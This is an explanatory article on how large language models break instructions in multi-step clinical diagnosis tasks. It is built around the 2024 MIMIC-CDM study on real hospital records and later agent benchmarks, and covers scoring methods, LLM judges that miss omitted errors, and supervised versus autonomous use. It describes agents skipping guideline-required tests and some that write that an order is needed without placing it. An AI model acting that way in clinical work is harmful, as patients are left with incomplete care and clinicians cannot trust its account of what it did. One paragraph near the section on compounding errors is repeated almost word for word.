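# How large language models fail to follow instructions in multi-step clinical tasks, and what this means for autonomous use

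## What is an instruction-following failure in clinical work, and how is it counted?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to continue text and then trained further to answer requests. In clinical work, its instructions specify which tests it may order, what form its answers must take, which checks come before a prescription, and when to stop and ask. An instruction-following failure is an output that breaks an explicit instruction, whether or not its medical content is right. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024), a study of real hospital cases published in *Nature Medicine*, gave these failures as one reason why the models of the time needed extensive supervision by clinicians. How serious the failures look depends a good deal on how they are counted, because an output that passes under one method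 can fail under another.

### A patient with abdominal pain

When a patient comes to the emergency department with acute abdominal pain, a doctor takes the history, examines the abdomen, orders blood tests, perhaps requests a scan, and makes a diagnosis once the findings allow it. Hager and colleagues simulated this process with findings from the electronic health records (EHRs) of 2,400 patients at a Boston hospital who had appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) or pancreatitis.

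The model begins with the patient's history and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions it receives before the conversation starts. It writes down its thoughts and then either asks for more information or gives a diagnosis and treatment plan. A request for information consists of the word "action", followed by physical examination, laboratory test or imaging, and then an "action input" that names the item wanted, such as a complete blood count. A request for an outside action in a fixed form like this is a tool call. The software looks up the finding, returns it and prompts the model again. An LLM that repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result until it finishes is an agent.

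*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026), a larger test partly by the same researchers, follows the same design. It gives agents five tools and 10,000 cases covering 19 diseases. The agent has to specify exactly what it is requesting, for example an examination of the abdomen alone. After ten rounds of tool calls, the software prompts it to stop and commit to a diagnosis.

### Four kinds of instruction

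A model that correctly recognises a patient's pancreatitis can still break instructions about output format, permitted tools, required steps and limits that apply throughout the task.

The plainest instruction-following failure is a wrong output format. The instructions ask for "action: physical examination" and the model writes "perform a physical examination" in the middle of a paragraph. Any doctor would understand the request, but a program that looks for the word "action" finds nothing to carry out. A tool call that lacks the required form is also a format failure. Medical knowledge does little to prevent these failures. *ClinFusion* (2026) reports that general-purpose models often stop following format requirements after extra training on medical data, even when the medical knowledge in the answer is correct. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models*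 (2026) similarly concludes from Meditron-7B, a small model pretrained on medical articles and guidelines, that a buyer who checks only for knowledge may end up with a system that is "functionally unusable in structured workflows".

A model can also try to use a tool it was not given, an error called tool hallucination. For example, an agent that has only examination, laboratory and imaging tools makes this error if it requests a surgical consultation, even if the suspicion behind the request is sound.

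Required steps are harder to judge, because whether a skipped step counts as a failure depends on what the task includes. Leaving out a step that the instructions or the applicable guideline require is a procedural omission. Settling on a diagnosis before gathering the necessary information is premature closure, an error that doctors also make. The guidelines for pancreatitis, for example, call for blood tests of inflammation, pancreatic enzymes and severity. Schwethelm and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a smaller Google model, diagnosed more cases correctly with extended reasoning than with minimal reasoning (84.2% against 81.9% over all 19 diseases). But with extended reasoning it obtained at least one result from every required category in only 47.1% of pancreatitis cases, compared with 78.7% with minimal reasoning. Ordering fewer tests may be reasonable if the task is only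 to name the disease, but if the task includes following the guideline, more than half of these patients had an incomplete work-up. A missing severity test also matters for treatment, even when the diagnosis is correct.

Standing limits are instructions that apply throughout the case, such as to ask if information is missing, not to prescribe before the allergies are known, or to refer the patient above a certain level of risk. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a test for primary care, treats holding back for safety as a separate clinical outcome. Of the 16 models tested, leading ones with high diagnostic accuracy violated safety constraints in more than half of the high-risk cases. *MedXIAOHE* (2026) describes clinical instructions as difficult because they are often long, build up over many turns, and may contain implicit constraints or conflict with one another.

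An agent can follow every instruction and still get the answer wrong. It can word every request properly, order every required test, ask about allergies, and then diagnose appendicitis in a patient with diverticulitis. Similarly, a well-formed question can add nothing, so *Format Inertia* (2025), which studies models that interview patients before a consultation, scores each question both for its form and for whether it draws out new information that the diagnosis needs.

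Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SciMIF*, cross-tabulated correctness and compliance with instructions for questions in chemistry, biology and other sciences. For every model they compared, fewer than 30% of answers were both correct and compliant. About 20% were correct but broke at least one constraint, and for several models more than 30% were compliant but wrong. The questions were not clinical, so the exact shares should not be applied to a hospital. Clinical evaluations should still measure correctness and compliance separately, because a single accuracy figure does not show which of the two a model has trouble with.

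### Strict and lenient scoring

Instruction following can be scored strictly, by accepting only the prescribed form, or leniently, by accepting other wording when the intended meaning is clear. Hager and colleagues did both. Their software matched requests against long lists of synonyms and supplied the finding whenever it could, but it also logged each breach. The breaches were therefore counted, but a clumsy phrase did not end the case and lower the diagnostic score because of wording. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports two figures for general-purpose models. Strict accuracy tests the output as it stands, while loose accuracy first removes the opening or closing line and certain font marks, so that an opening pleasantry does not count as a failure.

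How strictly to count failures depends on who or what reads the output. A clinician loses nothing when an answer runs ten words over its limit, and the checklist in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) allows a deviation of that size. For a program that passes orders to a laboratory, the relevant score is the strict one, which counts every deviation as a failure.

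The result also depends on whether scoring counts individual constraints or whole instructions. On Shen and colleagues' chemistry questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 satisfied 72.87% of the individual constraints on average, but only 46.33% of the instructions in full. *CCR-Bench* (2026), which covers industrial tasks, including a medical example, shows a wider gap. Its best model scored 0.817 on a soft measure that credits partial compliance and 0.415 on a hard measure that does not. For example, a pancreatitis work-up that includes two of its three test categories is two-thirds complete if partial compliance counts, but a failure if the whole instruction must be met.

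### Checklists and LLM judges

Fixed software checks can verify some requirements, such as whether the order exists and whether it names the right patient. For requirements that can only be checked by reading the text, researchers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, usually against a written checklist. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods for administrative healthcare work, such as obtaining an insurer's approval for a treatment. An agent passes only if it satisfies both the fixed checks and the judge.

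LLM judges also need to be tested. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of clinical notes, one complete and one with a single planted error, and measured how often the flawed note got the lower score. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the fact-by-fact method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and agreed with the fact-by-fact method every time. The sample was small, and the physician was one of the paper's authors.

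How well an LLM judge detects errors depends on which parts of a run it sees. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six judges on runs from MedAgentBench, a simulated electronic health record (EHR) with 300 physician-written tasks. Ghafouri copied correct agent runs, planted one clinical error in each copy, and gave the judges the 416 faulty runs along with the originals. Judges that saw only the final answer could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. When they saw the tool calls, the EHR's responses and the agent's reasoning, they flagged faulty runs 75 percentage points more often than the originals. The EHR's responses accounted for much of the gain, and the agent's reasoning for none of it. Even so, if one run in a hundred contained an error, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct.

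### Running the same case again

An agent that passes a case once may fail it the next time. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) describes the usual measures for *k* attempts at each case. Pass@k is the share of cases the agent gets right at least once, and pass^k is the share it gets right every time. Verdict agreement is the share of cases on which all attempts give the same answer, right or wrong. It helps identify models that repeat the same mistake.

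These measures can give very different results. In the test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resolved 20.9% of tasks on an average attempt, 30.7% at least once in three attempts and 9.3% on all three. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, resolved 28.0% on an average attempt and 18.7% on all three. Pass^k is the more informative measure for a service that will see each patient once and has to be dependable.

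Comparing verdicts still misses some of the variation between runs. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, ran 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each with identical inputs and compared the orders themselves. The larger of their two models, at a setting that lets the output vary, placed orders in 43 tasks, and the set of orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of them, an order appeared in some runs but not others. In 22 of the 43, the benchmark still returned the same failing verdict all five times. Both models were small, with fewer than ten billion parameters, so the finding shows that such variation exists but does not give a rate for stronger systems.

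### From errors per action to errors per patient

Test results often come as a rate per action, while a hospital needs to know how many patients are affected. Let *p* be the probability that one action breaks an instruction, and *n* the number of actions the agent takes for one patient. A single action is free of error with probability 1 − *p*. If the actions are independent, meaning that an error in one neither raises nor lowers the chance of an error in another, then all *n* are free of error with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability that a patient's case contains at least one error is the remainder:

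1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Schwethelm and colleagues provide realistic values for the formula. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate agent in their comparison, made about seven tool calls per patient, and about 2% of its calls were malformed. Since 0.98^7 is 0.868, about 13% of patients would have at least one malformed call. The table applies the formula to four of the agents, and its last column is calculated from the two measured columns.

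| Agent | Mean calls per patient | Malformed calls | Patients with at least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.54 | 0.56% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.95 | 2.01% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, reasoning on | 2.95 | 5.30% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 9.09 | 8.10% | 54% |

Qwen3.6 has more than twice the error rate per call of Gemini 3.5 Flash, but its errors affect nearly the same share of patients because it makes fewer than half as many calls. An agent that makes seven calls per patient would need an error rate of about 0.14% per call to keep the share of affected patients below 1%.

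Errors at different steps of a task are often not independent. They cluster when a model is good at some cases and bad at others. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long software workflows, GPT-5.5 completed single segments 94.9% of the time. If the segments were independent, it would succeed on about 35% of 20-segment chains, but the observed rate was 72.7%. The rate was higher partly because the grading did not check every intermediate segment, and partly because a model that handled the early segments of a workflow tended to handle the later ones too.

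An error can also cause further errors, because the wrong entry stays in the conversation and the model builds on it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of long tasks outside medicine, estimates that this pattern accounts for roughly 20% to 48% of failures in three agent benchmarks, based on a manual and admittedly subjective reading.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of long tasks outside medicine, reports that roughly 20% to 48% of all failures in three agent benchmarks resemble this pattern. These figures come from a manual reading that involves subjective judgement.

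*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats the formula that assumes independent errors as only a baseline. The true figure can be far from that baseline over long runs, but the possible range is narrower over seven actions. If the error rate averages 2% across all seven, at most 7 × 2% = 14% of patients can be affected, however the errors depend on one another. The minimum is 2%, which occurs when the same 2% of patients have an error at every action. The 13% is therefore near the top of this range.

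### What a clean test proves

Suppose an agent works through 300 patients without a failure. If its true failure rate were *q*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *q*)^300, which drops to 5% when *q* is about 1%. The test therefore rules out failure rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but the agent could still fail for one patient in a hundred. As a rule of thumb, the upper bound is three divided by the number of cases, so a hospital that wants to exclude a rate above one in a thousand needs about 3,000 cases without a failure.

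The calculation assumes that the test patients resemble those the agent will handle later, and that each is a separate case, so testing the agent on the same 30 patients ten times does not count as testing it on 300. The calculation also covers only failures the scoring method can detect.

### Errors that software catches, and silent ones

A malformed request is usually easy to detect because the software cannot read it and returns an error message. The agent then tries again. In the simulation by Hager and colleagues, a request for a nonexistent tool prompted a reminder of the tools available. Such errors are recoverable. They take extra time and computing but may never affect the patient. The 13% above is the share of patients with at least one malformed request, whether or not they were harmed.

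A silent error is one that the software has no reason to reject. For example, an agent that orders potassium without first looking up the patient's potassium level still submits a valid order. Ghafouri planted 38 errors of this type, and MedAgentBench's grader accepted them all. A rule-based program that checked each step caught all 38. Combined with a majority vote of the LLM judges, it detected 97% of planted errors of all types. The program also flagged silent errors that had not been planted, in nine of 587 runs that the grader had accepted. In those nine, the agent was right to place no order but had never retrieved the laboratory result that would justify the decision.

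The surrounding software helps determine which type an error becomes. MedAgentBench confirms any order it can parse, without sending it to the record server. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the agent received a success message even for orders addressed to a destination that the real server rejects. If the agent had received the server's rejection, it would have had a chance to correct the error.

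### From supervision to autonomous use

Under supervision, a clinician reviews the model's output before it affects the patient. In autonomous use, the output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case first. Models can also have intermediate levels of autonomy. A model used as a second reader offers an opinion on findings that clinicians have already gathered. A model may also choose the tests while a clinician signs each order, or carry out routine orders on its own and pass the rest to a clinician.

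*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes treating autonomy as a limited permission that the hospital can revoke. The agent suggests a step, and separate software determines whether it is allowed, what evidence it needs and when a clinician must intervene. In a short review of clinical agents, Ardic (2026) likewise treats human oversight as a safeguard of the deployment rather than a capability of the agent. The same model can therefore work under close review in one ward and with wide permissions in another.

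How serious a failure is depends on how the model is used. A badly formatted opinion is a minor problem for a clinician reading it, but it can halt an automated chain of orders. A skipped laboratory check is dangerous in autonomous use, and supervision removes the danger only if the clinician looks at the steps as well as the conclusion. A clinician who sees only "pancreatitis" and a plausible treatment plan cannot tell which tests the agent never ordered. People also tend to accept machine suggestions they should have rejected, which is known as automation bias.

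## What did the first large test on real hospital records find?

By early 2024, language models were scoring well above the pass mark on medical licensing exams. Those exams supply every relevant finding and usually a list of possible answers, whereas an emergency doctor must decide which information to gather. Hager and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that had tested a model on the whole diagnostic workflow, and it used 36 hypothetical patients and curated lists of answers. Their study, published in July 2024, used real records and had the models request each finding. The models diagnosed patients less accurately than doctors did, skipped tests that guidelines require and often failed to follow instructions on how to answer.

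### The patients and their records

Abdominal pain accounts for about a tenth of emergency department visits. The study's 2,400 patients came from MIMIC-IV, a public research database with the de-identified records of almost 300,000 people who attended Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. Of these patients, 957 had appendicitis, 648 had cholecystitis, 538 had pancreatitis and 257 had diverticulitis. The researchers chose these four diseases partly because standard tests can tell them apart.

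*MIMIC-IV-Ext Clinical Decision Making* (Hager, Jungmann and Rueckert, 2024) includes patients only if one of the four diseases was listed first in their discharge diagnosis. The researchers removed anyone with two of the four, anyone whose history already named the disease (mostly transfers), and anyone without a physical examination, laboratory results or imaging. They kept only the findings from each radiology report, because the conclusions often state the diagnosis. Where a laboratory test had several values, they kept the first, so the dataset describes patients before treatment and does not record whether they later improved or got worse.

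The resulting dataset, MIMIC-CDM (for "clinical decision making"), contains 138,788 laboratory results and 5,959 radiology reports. A second version, MIMIC-CDM-FI (for "full information"), gives the model the history, examination, relevant laboratory results and abdominal imaging all at once, so the model only has to name the disease, much as a second reader would. The difference between a model's scores on the two versions shows how much accuracy it loses when it has to gather the evidence itself.

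### How a case ran

All the models were based on the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta had released for download. This version has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training). Three models did the full task: Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own conversational version; OASST, trained partly on messages from volunteers; and WizardLM, which Microsoft trained on machine-generated instructions. Two medically trained versions, Clinical Camel and Meditron, produced nonsensical and repetitive text there, so the researchers tested them only with full information.

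The system prompt allowed the model to reply with either a request for information or a final diagnosis and treatment. It told the model to put all reasoning in the thought at the start of the reply and to keep the other fields "direct and to the point". The software cut the model off as soon as it began to write the observation, because the model might otherwise have invented the test result.

In their supplement, Hager and colleagues show WizardLM working through a synthetic case of a woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. The model requested a physical examination, several panels of blood and urine tests, and then an ultrasound, but the record did not contain one. The software suggested another type of imaging, and WizardLM requested a CT scan, which showed an enlarged and inflamed appendix. It then gave "surgery" as its next action and "appendectomy" as the input. No such tool existed,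 so the software listed the three that did, and WizardLM replied with the correct diagnosis and recommended removing the appendix. The tool hallucination added one exchange, and the clinical idea behind it was sound. Earlier, the model had described a blood pressure of 104/69 as slightly elevated, and this mistake triggered no error message.

The researchers counted failures to follow instructions when the model stated its next action, chose a tool or gave its diagnosis. "Order labs" was an action error because the model should have written "action: laboratory tests". "Consult specialist" and "consider the evidence" were tool hallucinations. Even a clause about the patient's symptoms before the word "appendicitis" could count as a diagnosis error.

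### How often the models broke the instructions

The models made an action error about once every two to four patients, requested a nonexistent tool once every two to five, and made a diagnosis error once every three to five. *Evaluating and Mitigating Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Making*, the study's January 2024 preprint by Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, gives separate figures for each model. The table shows the average number of patients per error, so higher is better.

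| Model | Action error | Tool hallucination | Diagnosis error | Diagnosis error with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 1.91 | 2.20 | 3.18 | 1.12 |
| OASST | 3.90 | 5.48 | 4.55 | 6.60 |
| WizardLM | 2.13 | 2.41 | 3.64 | 28.21 |

Dividing 1 by each figure gives the number of errors per patient. Assuming no error was counted in two categories, the errors in the full task add up to about 1.3 per patient for Llama 2 Chat, 1.2 for WizardLM and 0.7 for OASST. Several errors may fall on the same patient, so these sums don't show the share of patients affected. They also don't show the error rate per request. A model that requests few tests has few chances to word a request badly, and WizardLM often left out tests that the others ordered.

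The last column shows results from a different prompt, which required a single diagnosis and no further information. With this prompt, WizardLM erred for one patient in 28, compared with about one in four in the full task. Llama 2 Chat did worse with this prompt, erring for almost every patient, compared with about one in three in the full task. A model's compliance with one set of format rules is therefore a poor predictor of its compliance with another, so a hospital would have to test the prompt it intends to use.

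### Diagnoses with and without help

Accuracy fell by 11 to 13 percentage points when the models had to gather the evidence themselves. Each cell in the table shows accuracy with full information, followed by accuracy in the full task. The table combines figures from the paper and its supplement, and the mean weights each disease equally.

| Model | Appendicitis | Cholecystitis | Diverticulitis | Pancreatitis | Mean |
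|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 95.1% / 74.6% | 48.1% / 33.8% | 44.0% / 34.2% | 48.0% / 39.2% | 58.8% / 45.5% |
| OASST | 96.9% / 82.0% | 61.4% / 48.0% | 48.2% / 45.5% | 64.5% / 44.1% | 67.8% / 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 96.5% / 78.4% | 37.4% / 47.4% | 52.9% / 44.4% | 73.8% / 45.5% | 65.1% / 53.9% |

Appendicitis was the easiest disease, probably because 791 of the 957 patients had a radiology report that directly described the appendix as dilated, enlarged or full of fluid. The one exception to the general decline was WizardLM, which did ten points better on cholecystitis when it chose its own tests. The full information was apparently more than it could process well, which fits the later experiments on the amount of information.

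To compare the models with humans, the researchers gave four hospital doctors the full information on 80 of the patients, 20 with each disease. Three were German doctors with two to four years of experience, and the fourth was an American with 29 years. The researchers mixed in another 20 patients with conditions such as hernia or gastritis so the doctors would not notice that the study covered only four diseases. The German doctors diagnosed 87.5% of the 80 correctly on average, and the American 92.5%. TUM's *Are AI-chatbots suitable for hospitals?* (2024), a press release from the Technical University of Munich, gives the doctors' overall accuracy as 89% and the best model's as 73%.

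The worst result for any disease was on gallbladder inflammation, which one model recognised in only 13% of cases. Meditron in particular failed on this disease because it usually answered "gallstones" without mentioning inflammation. Patients with gallstones but no inflammation may need quite different treatment, so the omission matters even if the answer might deserve some credit.

All five models scored significantly below the doctors. The comparison covered only 80 patients and four doctors, and running each model on every case 20 times made its average on these patients more precise without adding new ones. Still, the gap was 16 to 25 points, and there was no sign that the 80 cases were unusually hard for the models, since the best model again averaged 73% across all 2,400 patients with full information.

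### Skipped examinations and misread results

The guidelines for all four diseases recommend a physical examination, preferably as the first step. Llama 2 Chat requested one for 98.1% of patients, OASST for 87.7% and WizardLM for 63.9%. For blood tests, the researchers defined the categories each guideline requires and accepted any one test from a category. No model covered the categories consistently. Among patients with pancreatitis, OASST ordered a pancreatic enzyme test for 56.5%, the best result of the three. WizardLM ordered a test for inflammation for only 24.3%. The models also often diagnosed patients without any abdominal scan.

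Hager and colleagues interpret these gaps as a tendency to diagnose before considering all the facts, or premature closure. The comparison with doctors is somewhat unfair. The doctors ordered every required category of test for every patient, but their records cover the whole hospital stay and can include tests from after the diagnosis, whereas a model's count stops when it names a disease. The system prompt also contained no instruction to follow a guideline. It named the tools and the two forms of reply and asked for a correct diagnosis and treatment advice. The missing tests are procedural omissions because the guidelines require them, but they do not show that a model would skip a test it had been explicitly told to order.

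The models often misread laboratory results. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave each model a laboratory value with its normal range and asked whether the value was low, normal or high, which requires only comparing numbers. OASST classified 70.2% of the low values and 77.2% of the high ones correctly. The figures were 26.5% and 50.1% for Llama 2 Chat, and 45.8% and 24.1% for WizardLM. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Mistaking an abnormal result for a normal one triggers no error message, unlike requesting a nonexistent tool.

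Treatment advice was uneven too, even though the researchers scored it only for patients whom the model had diagnosed correctly. According to the preprint by Hager and colleagues, all three models recommended removing the appendix in about 97% of the appendicitis cases where surgeons had done so, but they mentioned antibiotics for only 6% to 26% of patients with appendicitis. The models may have left out antibiotics partly because the prompt asked for a treatment field that was direct and to the point. In the synthetic example, WizardLM named only the operation. The request for brevity cannot explain the advice for severe cases, however. Among correctly diagnosed patients with diverticulitis whose surgeons had removed part of the colon, the models proposed that operation in three of 31 answers.

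### Wording, order and quantity

The researchers next varied how they presented the same cases, always with full information. In one experiment, they asked for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis", which raised Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on diverticulitis by 7.0 points and lowered WizardLM's on cholecystitis by 10.6 points. Asking for the "primary diagnosis" raised Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by 8.7 points. A doctor would treat the three phrases as equivalent. These are the largest shifts for individual diseases, and they went in both directions, so no phrase was best in every case.

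The researchers also gave the models the examination, laboratory results and imaging in all six possible orders. For Llama 2 Chat on pancreatitis, the best and worst orders differed by 18.0 points. The largest difference was 7.9 points for OASST and 5.4 for WizardLM, both on cholecystitis. On appendicitis, the orders differed by less than one point for every model. The best order varied with the disease, so nobody could choose it without already suspecting the diagnosis.

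The models usually did best with the history and just one type of finding. On cholecystitis, giving only the radiology reports improved accuracy by 18.5 points for Llama 2 Chat and 16.5 for WizardLM. On pancreatitis, giving only the laboratory results improved it by 21.6 points for Llama 2 Chat and by about nine for each of the other two models. According to the preprint, all three models would reach an average accuracy of 71% to 72% if a clinician always picked the most helpful type of finding for the patient's disease. This upper limit is still well below the accuracy of the doctors, who had all the information.

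### Two attempted fixes

Hager and colleagues tried two remedies that require no further training. The first addressed the models' limit of 4,096 tokens (word fragments), or about 2,400 words, including their own output. When a conversation approached this limit, the software prompted the model to summarise the findings so far and replaced the originals with the summaries. Without this step, average accuracy in the full task fell by 1.3 points for Llama 2 Chat, 0.8 for OASST and 0.5 for WizardLM. Accuracy on diverticulitis fell more, by 2.7 to 4.7 points.

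The second remedy removed all normal laboratory results, so that the model saw only abnormal ones. With full information, this changed average accuracy as follows:

- Llama 2 Chat gained 6.0 points.
- WizardLM gained 3.9 points.
- OASST lost 0.9 points.

Most of the gain came from cholecystitis, where Llama 2 Chat improved by 16.8 points and WizardLM by 14.8. On pancreatitis, OASST lost 6.1 points and WizardLM 4.1. A normal result is often evidence against a disease, so a doctor would want to see it. The researchers regarded the filter as a stopgap and left it out of their other experiments. They judged both remedies by diagnostic accuracy, so the study offers no tested way to reduce format errors or tool hallucinations.

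### The argument for supervision

The paper gives several reasons for supervision, and they do not all support the same kind. One is accuracy. Models that diagnose worse than doctors would lower the quality of care if nobody checked them, and the missing tests and poor treatment advice add to the danger. Checking for such errors takes medical knowledge, so this reason supports supervision by clinicians.

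Hager and colleagues grant that many of the models' failures to follow format instructions are easy to catch, but consider them so frequent that people would need to check extensively that the system had interpreted the model's output correctly. Their own software weakens this point, because it recognised synonyms, supplied the findings and corrected requests for nonexistent tools without a doctor's involvement. Building it took considerable effort, and a dictionary of test names that works for four abdominal diseases might not be enough for a whole hospital. But if a model writes "order labs" in the wrong place, having a clinician correct it is expensive, and the obvious remedy is a better parser or a model that follows instructions more reliably.

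The models' sensitivity to how findings are presented is a problem when a doctor supervises them as well as when they work autonomously. To get the best results, the doctor would have to choose the wording, order and selection of findings to suit the disease they already suspected. This would take time and make the model more likely to agree with the doctor, so the hospital would lose the unbiased second opinion that might have justified using the model at all.

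The study tested the models alone, with no clinician reviewing and correcting their output, so it did not test whether supervision works. The researchers chose this design because it makes comparisons fair and avoids the cost of involving several doctors in every evaluation, and they named automation bias as a subject for later studies. They established that these models were unsafe without a check, but it is still an assumption that a clinician would catch enough of the errors.

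Their conclusion also became narrower before publication. The preprint's abstract called LLMs "not ready for clinical deployment", while the journal version says they are not ready for autonomous clinical decision-making. The journal version also limits the call for extensive supervision to "current" models and describes great potential for the technology once developers have resolved the problems.

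### How far the results reach

The test did not include the strongest models of the time. The data agreement for MIMIC-IV prohibited sending records to outside services such as OpenAI's, and repeated requests for access to Google's medical models failed. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, Llama 2 scored 58.4%, ahead of GPT-3.5 at 53.6% but far behind GPT-4 at 90.2%. That gap is too large to treat Llama 2 as representative even of the models that existed in 2024, although an exam score does not predict whether a model will write "action" in the right place. TUM also argues on principle for testing open models, because a company can change or withdraw a service that hundreds of hospitals depend on.

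The researchers tested compressed versions of the models that store each parameter in four bits, which let a 70-billion-parameter model fit on a single high-end graphics processor. They considered this an economically realistic set-up for a hospital and chose a compression method designed to preserve performance. Any small loss in performance may still affect exact formatting more than general medical knowledge, and the reported error rates are for the compressed models.

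The 4,096-token limit probably affected the results more. The relevant information averaged 2,080 tokens per patient and reached 15,023 in one case, not counting the instructions and the exchanges between model and software. If summarising every finding did not free enough space, the software forced the model to give a diagnosis. The limit could therefore have caused some of the diagnoses that seemed hasty, but it cannot explain why WizardLM so often failed to begin with a physical examination.

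Every patient in the test had one of four diseases and had received imaging. The study therefore could not measure how often a model would diagnose appendicitis in someone with a kidney stone, or send a patient with harmless pain for a scan. The records are in English and come from one American hospital. In the full task, each model ran once per patient, at a setting that always produces the same output, so the study did not measure how its behaviour would vary between attempts.

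The study also has no human baseline for following the instructions. The four doctors received each case as a document and named the main disease. They never had to request tests through labelled fields, so nobody knows how often a doctor would have put a request in the wrong place. This hardly matters for the format errors, since a program needs the right format whoever is writing. It matters more for the claim that any numerate person could classify the laboratory values perfectly, which the researchers assumed without testing. It also matters more for the skipped steps, where the useful comparison would be a doctor working under the same conditions.

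Daniel Rueckert, who led the team, thought it quite possible that in the foreseeable future a language model would be better suited to diagnosing patients from their history and test results. The team released its data and software so that others could test this. *MIMIC-CDM* remains in use. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (2026) tests a newer agent on the same 2,400 patients, and Schwethelm and colleagues based their larger benchmark on it.

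## Do current models still break the instructions they are given?

Current models break format instructions much less often than 2024 models did. They still lose track of instructions and details in long conversations, and when they work as agents, they sometimes write that an order is needed without placing it. Most of the evidence comes from models released in 2025 and the first half of 2026, so it probably understates what the newest models can do.

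### The diagnostic task with newer models

The benchmark that Schwethelm and colleagues published in November 2026 gives the agent less at the start than the 2024 test did. It sees the patient's demographic details and the complaint recorded at triage. Everything else has to come from one of five tools, including the history that the earlier models received without asking:

- The patient record has eight sections, such as allergies and current medication.
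- The physical examination covers six areas, such as the abdomen or the nervous system.
- The laboratory offers panels and individual tests.
- An imaging request has to pair a body region with a method, such as abdomen and CT.
- Clinical studies include electrocardiograms and colonoscopies.

The researchers tested five models, two of them at two levels of reasoning. The four larger models diagnosed 82% to 88% of the 10,000 patients correctly, while Qwen3.5 2B, which has only two billion parameters, diagnosed 51.3% correctly. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2024 models' 45% to 55% on the full task, because the new benchmark covers 19 diseases instead of four and gives the agent a list of the possible diagnoses. The researchers also selected patients whose records contained enough evidence, for example by requiring an electrocardiogram for a heart attack.

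Schwethelm and colleagues repeated the simpler version of the 2024 test, in which the model receives all the findings at once. They used the same four abdominal diseases, which allows a closer comparison. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B scored 90.4%, and even the two-billion-parameter model scored 82.0%, whereas the best 70-billion-parameter model of 2024 averaged 73%. Qwen3.6's score is within the range of the doctors in the 2024 study, although a larger share of its patients than of theirs had appendicitis, the easiest of the four diseases.

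The small model's 82.0% also suggests that it struggles mainly with running the investigation, since it can usually name the disease when someone else has collected the findings. When it has to choose the tests itself, it repeats requests, makes more malformed ones than any other model and often reaches the wrong answer. The wider range of diseases must account for part of the drop in accuracy.

### Malformed requests in 2024 and 2026

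The average number of malformed calls per patient is the share of calls that are malformed multiplied by the number of calls per patient. Unlike the share of patients with at least one error, this average does not depend on whether the errors are independent. The table shows its inverse, the average number of patients per malformed call. The last column shows how often the agent covered every required category of laboratory test in pancreatitis.

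| Model and reasoning | Correct diagnoses | Calls per patient | Patients per malformed request | Complete tests in pancreatitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, minimal | 87.9% | 6.95 | 7.2 | 94.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, minimal | 81.9% | 7.21 | 7.3 | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, high | 84.2% | 3.73 | 29 | 47.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, none | 83.7% | 5.54 | 32 | 57.9% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, off | 83.6% | 3.61 | 10 | 52.3% |
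| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, on | 82.6% | 2.95 | 6.4 | 19.9% |
| Qwen3.5 2B, none | 51.3% | 9.09 | 1.4 | 3.2% |

Among the current models, the larger ones made one malformed request for every 6 to 32 patients. The 2024 models made roughly one action error or tool hallucination for every one to two patients, assuming no error was counted in both categories. The larger current models therefore made about 3 to 30 times fewer faulty requests, depending on which models are compared. Qwen3.5 2B still makes faulty requests at the 2024 rate, but it is about 35 times smaller than the 2024 models.

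The comparison is only rough because some differences between the tests make the task harder for the newer agents and others make it easier. In 2024, "action: physical examination" was a complete request. The newer agents have to name the part of the body, and for a scan also the method, so there are more possible errors in each request. They also have to fetch the history, which adds calls. But the 2024 models had to learn an unfamiliar text format from the prompt alone and could process only about 2,400 words at a time, whereas developers now train models specifically to make tool calls.

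The two studies also counted different errors. Hager and colleagues counted badly worded requests and requests for nonexistent tools separately, while the newer study reports a single figure for malformed calls. The newer study also has no equivalent of the 2024 study's diagnosis errors, because its software checks whether the line marked as the final diagnosis contains the name of the disease, ignoring capitals and punctuation. A few extra words therefore don't count as an error.

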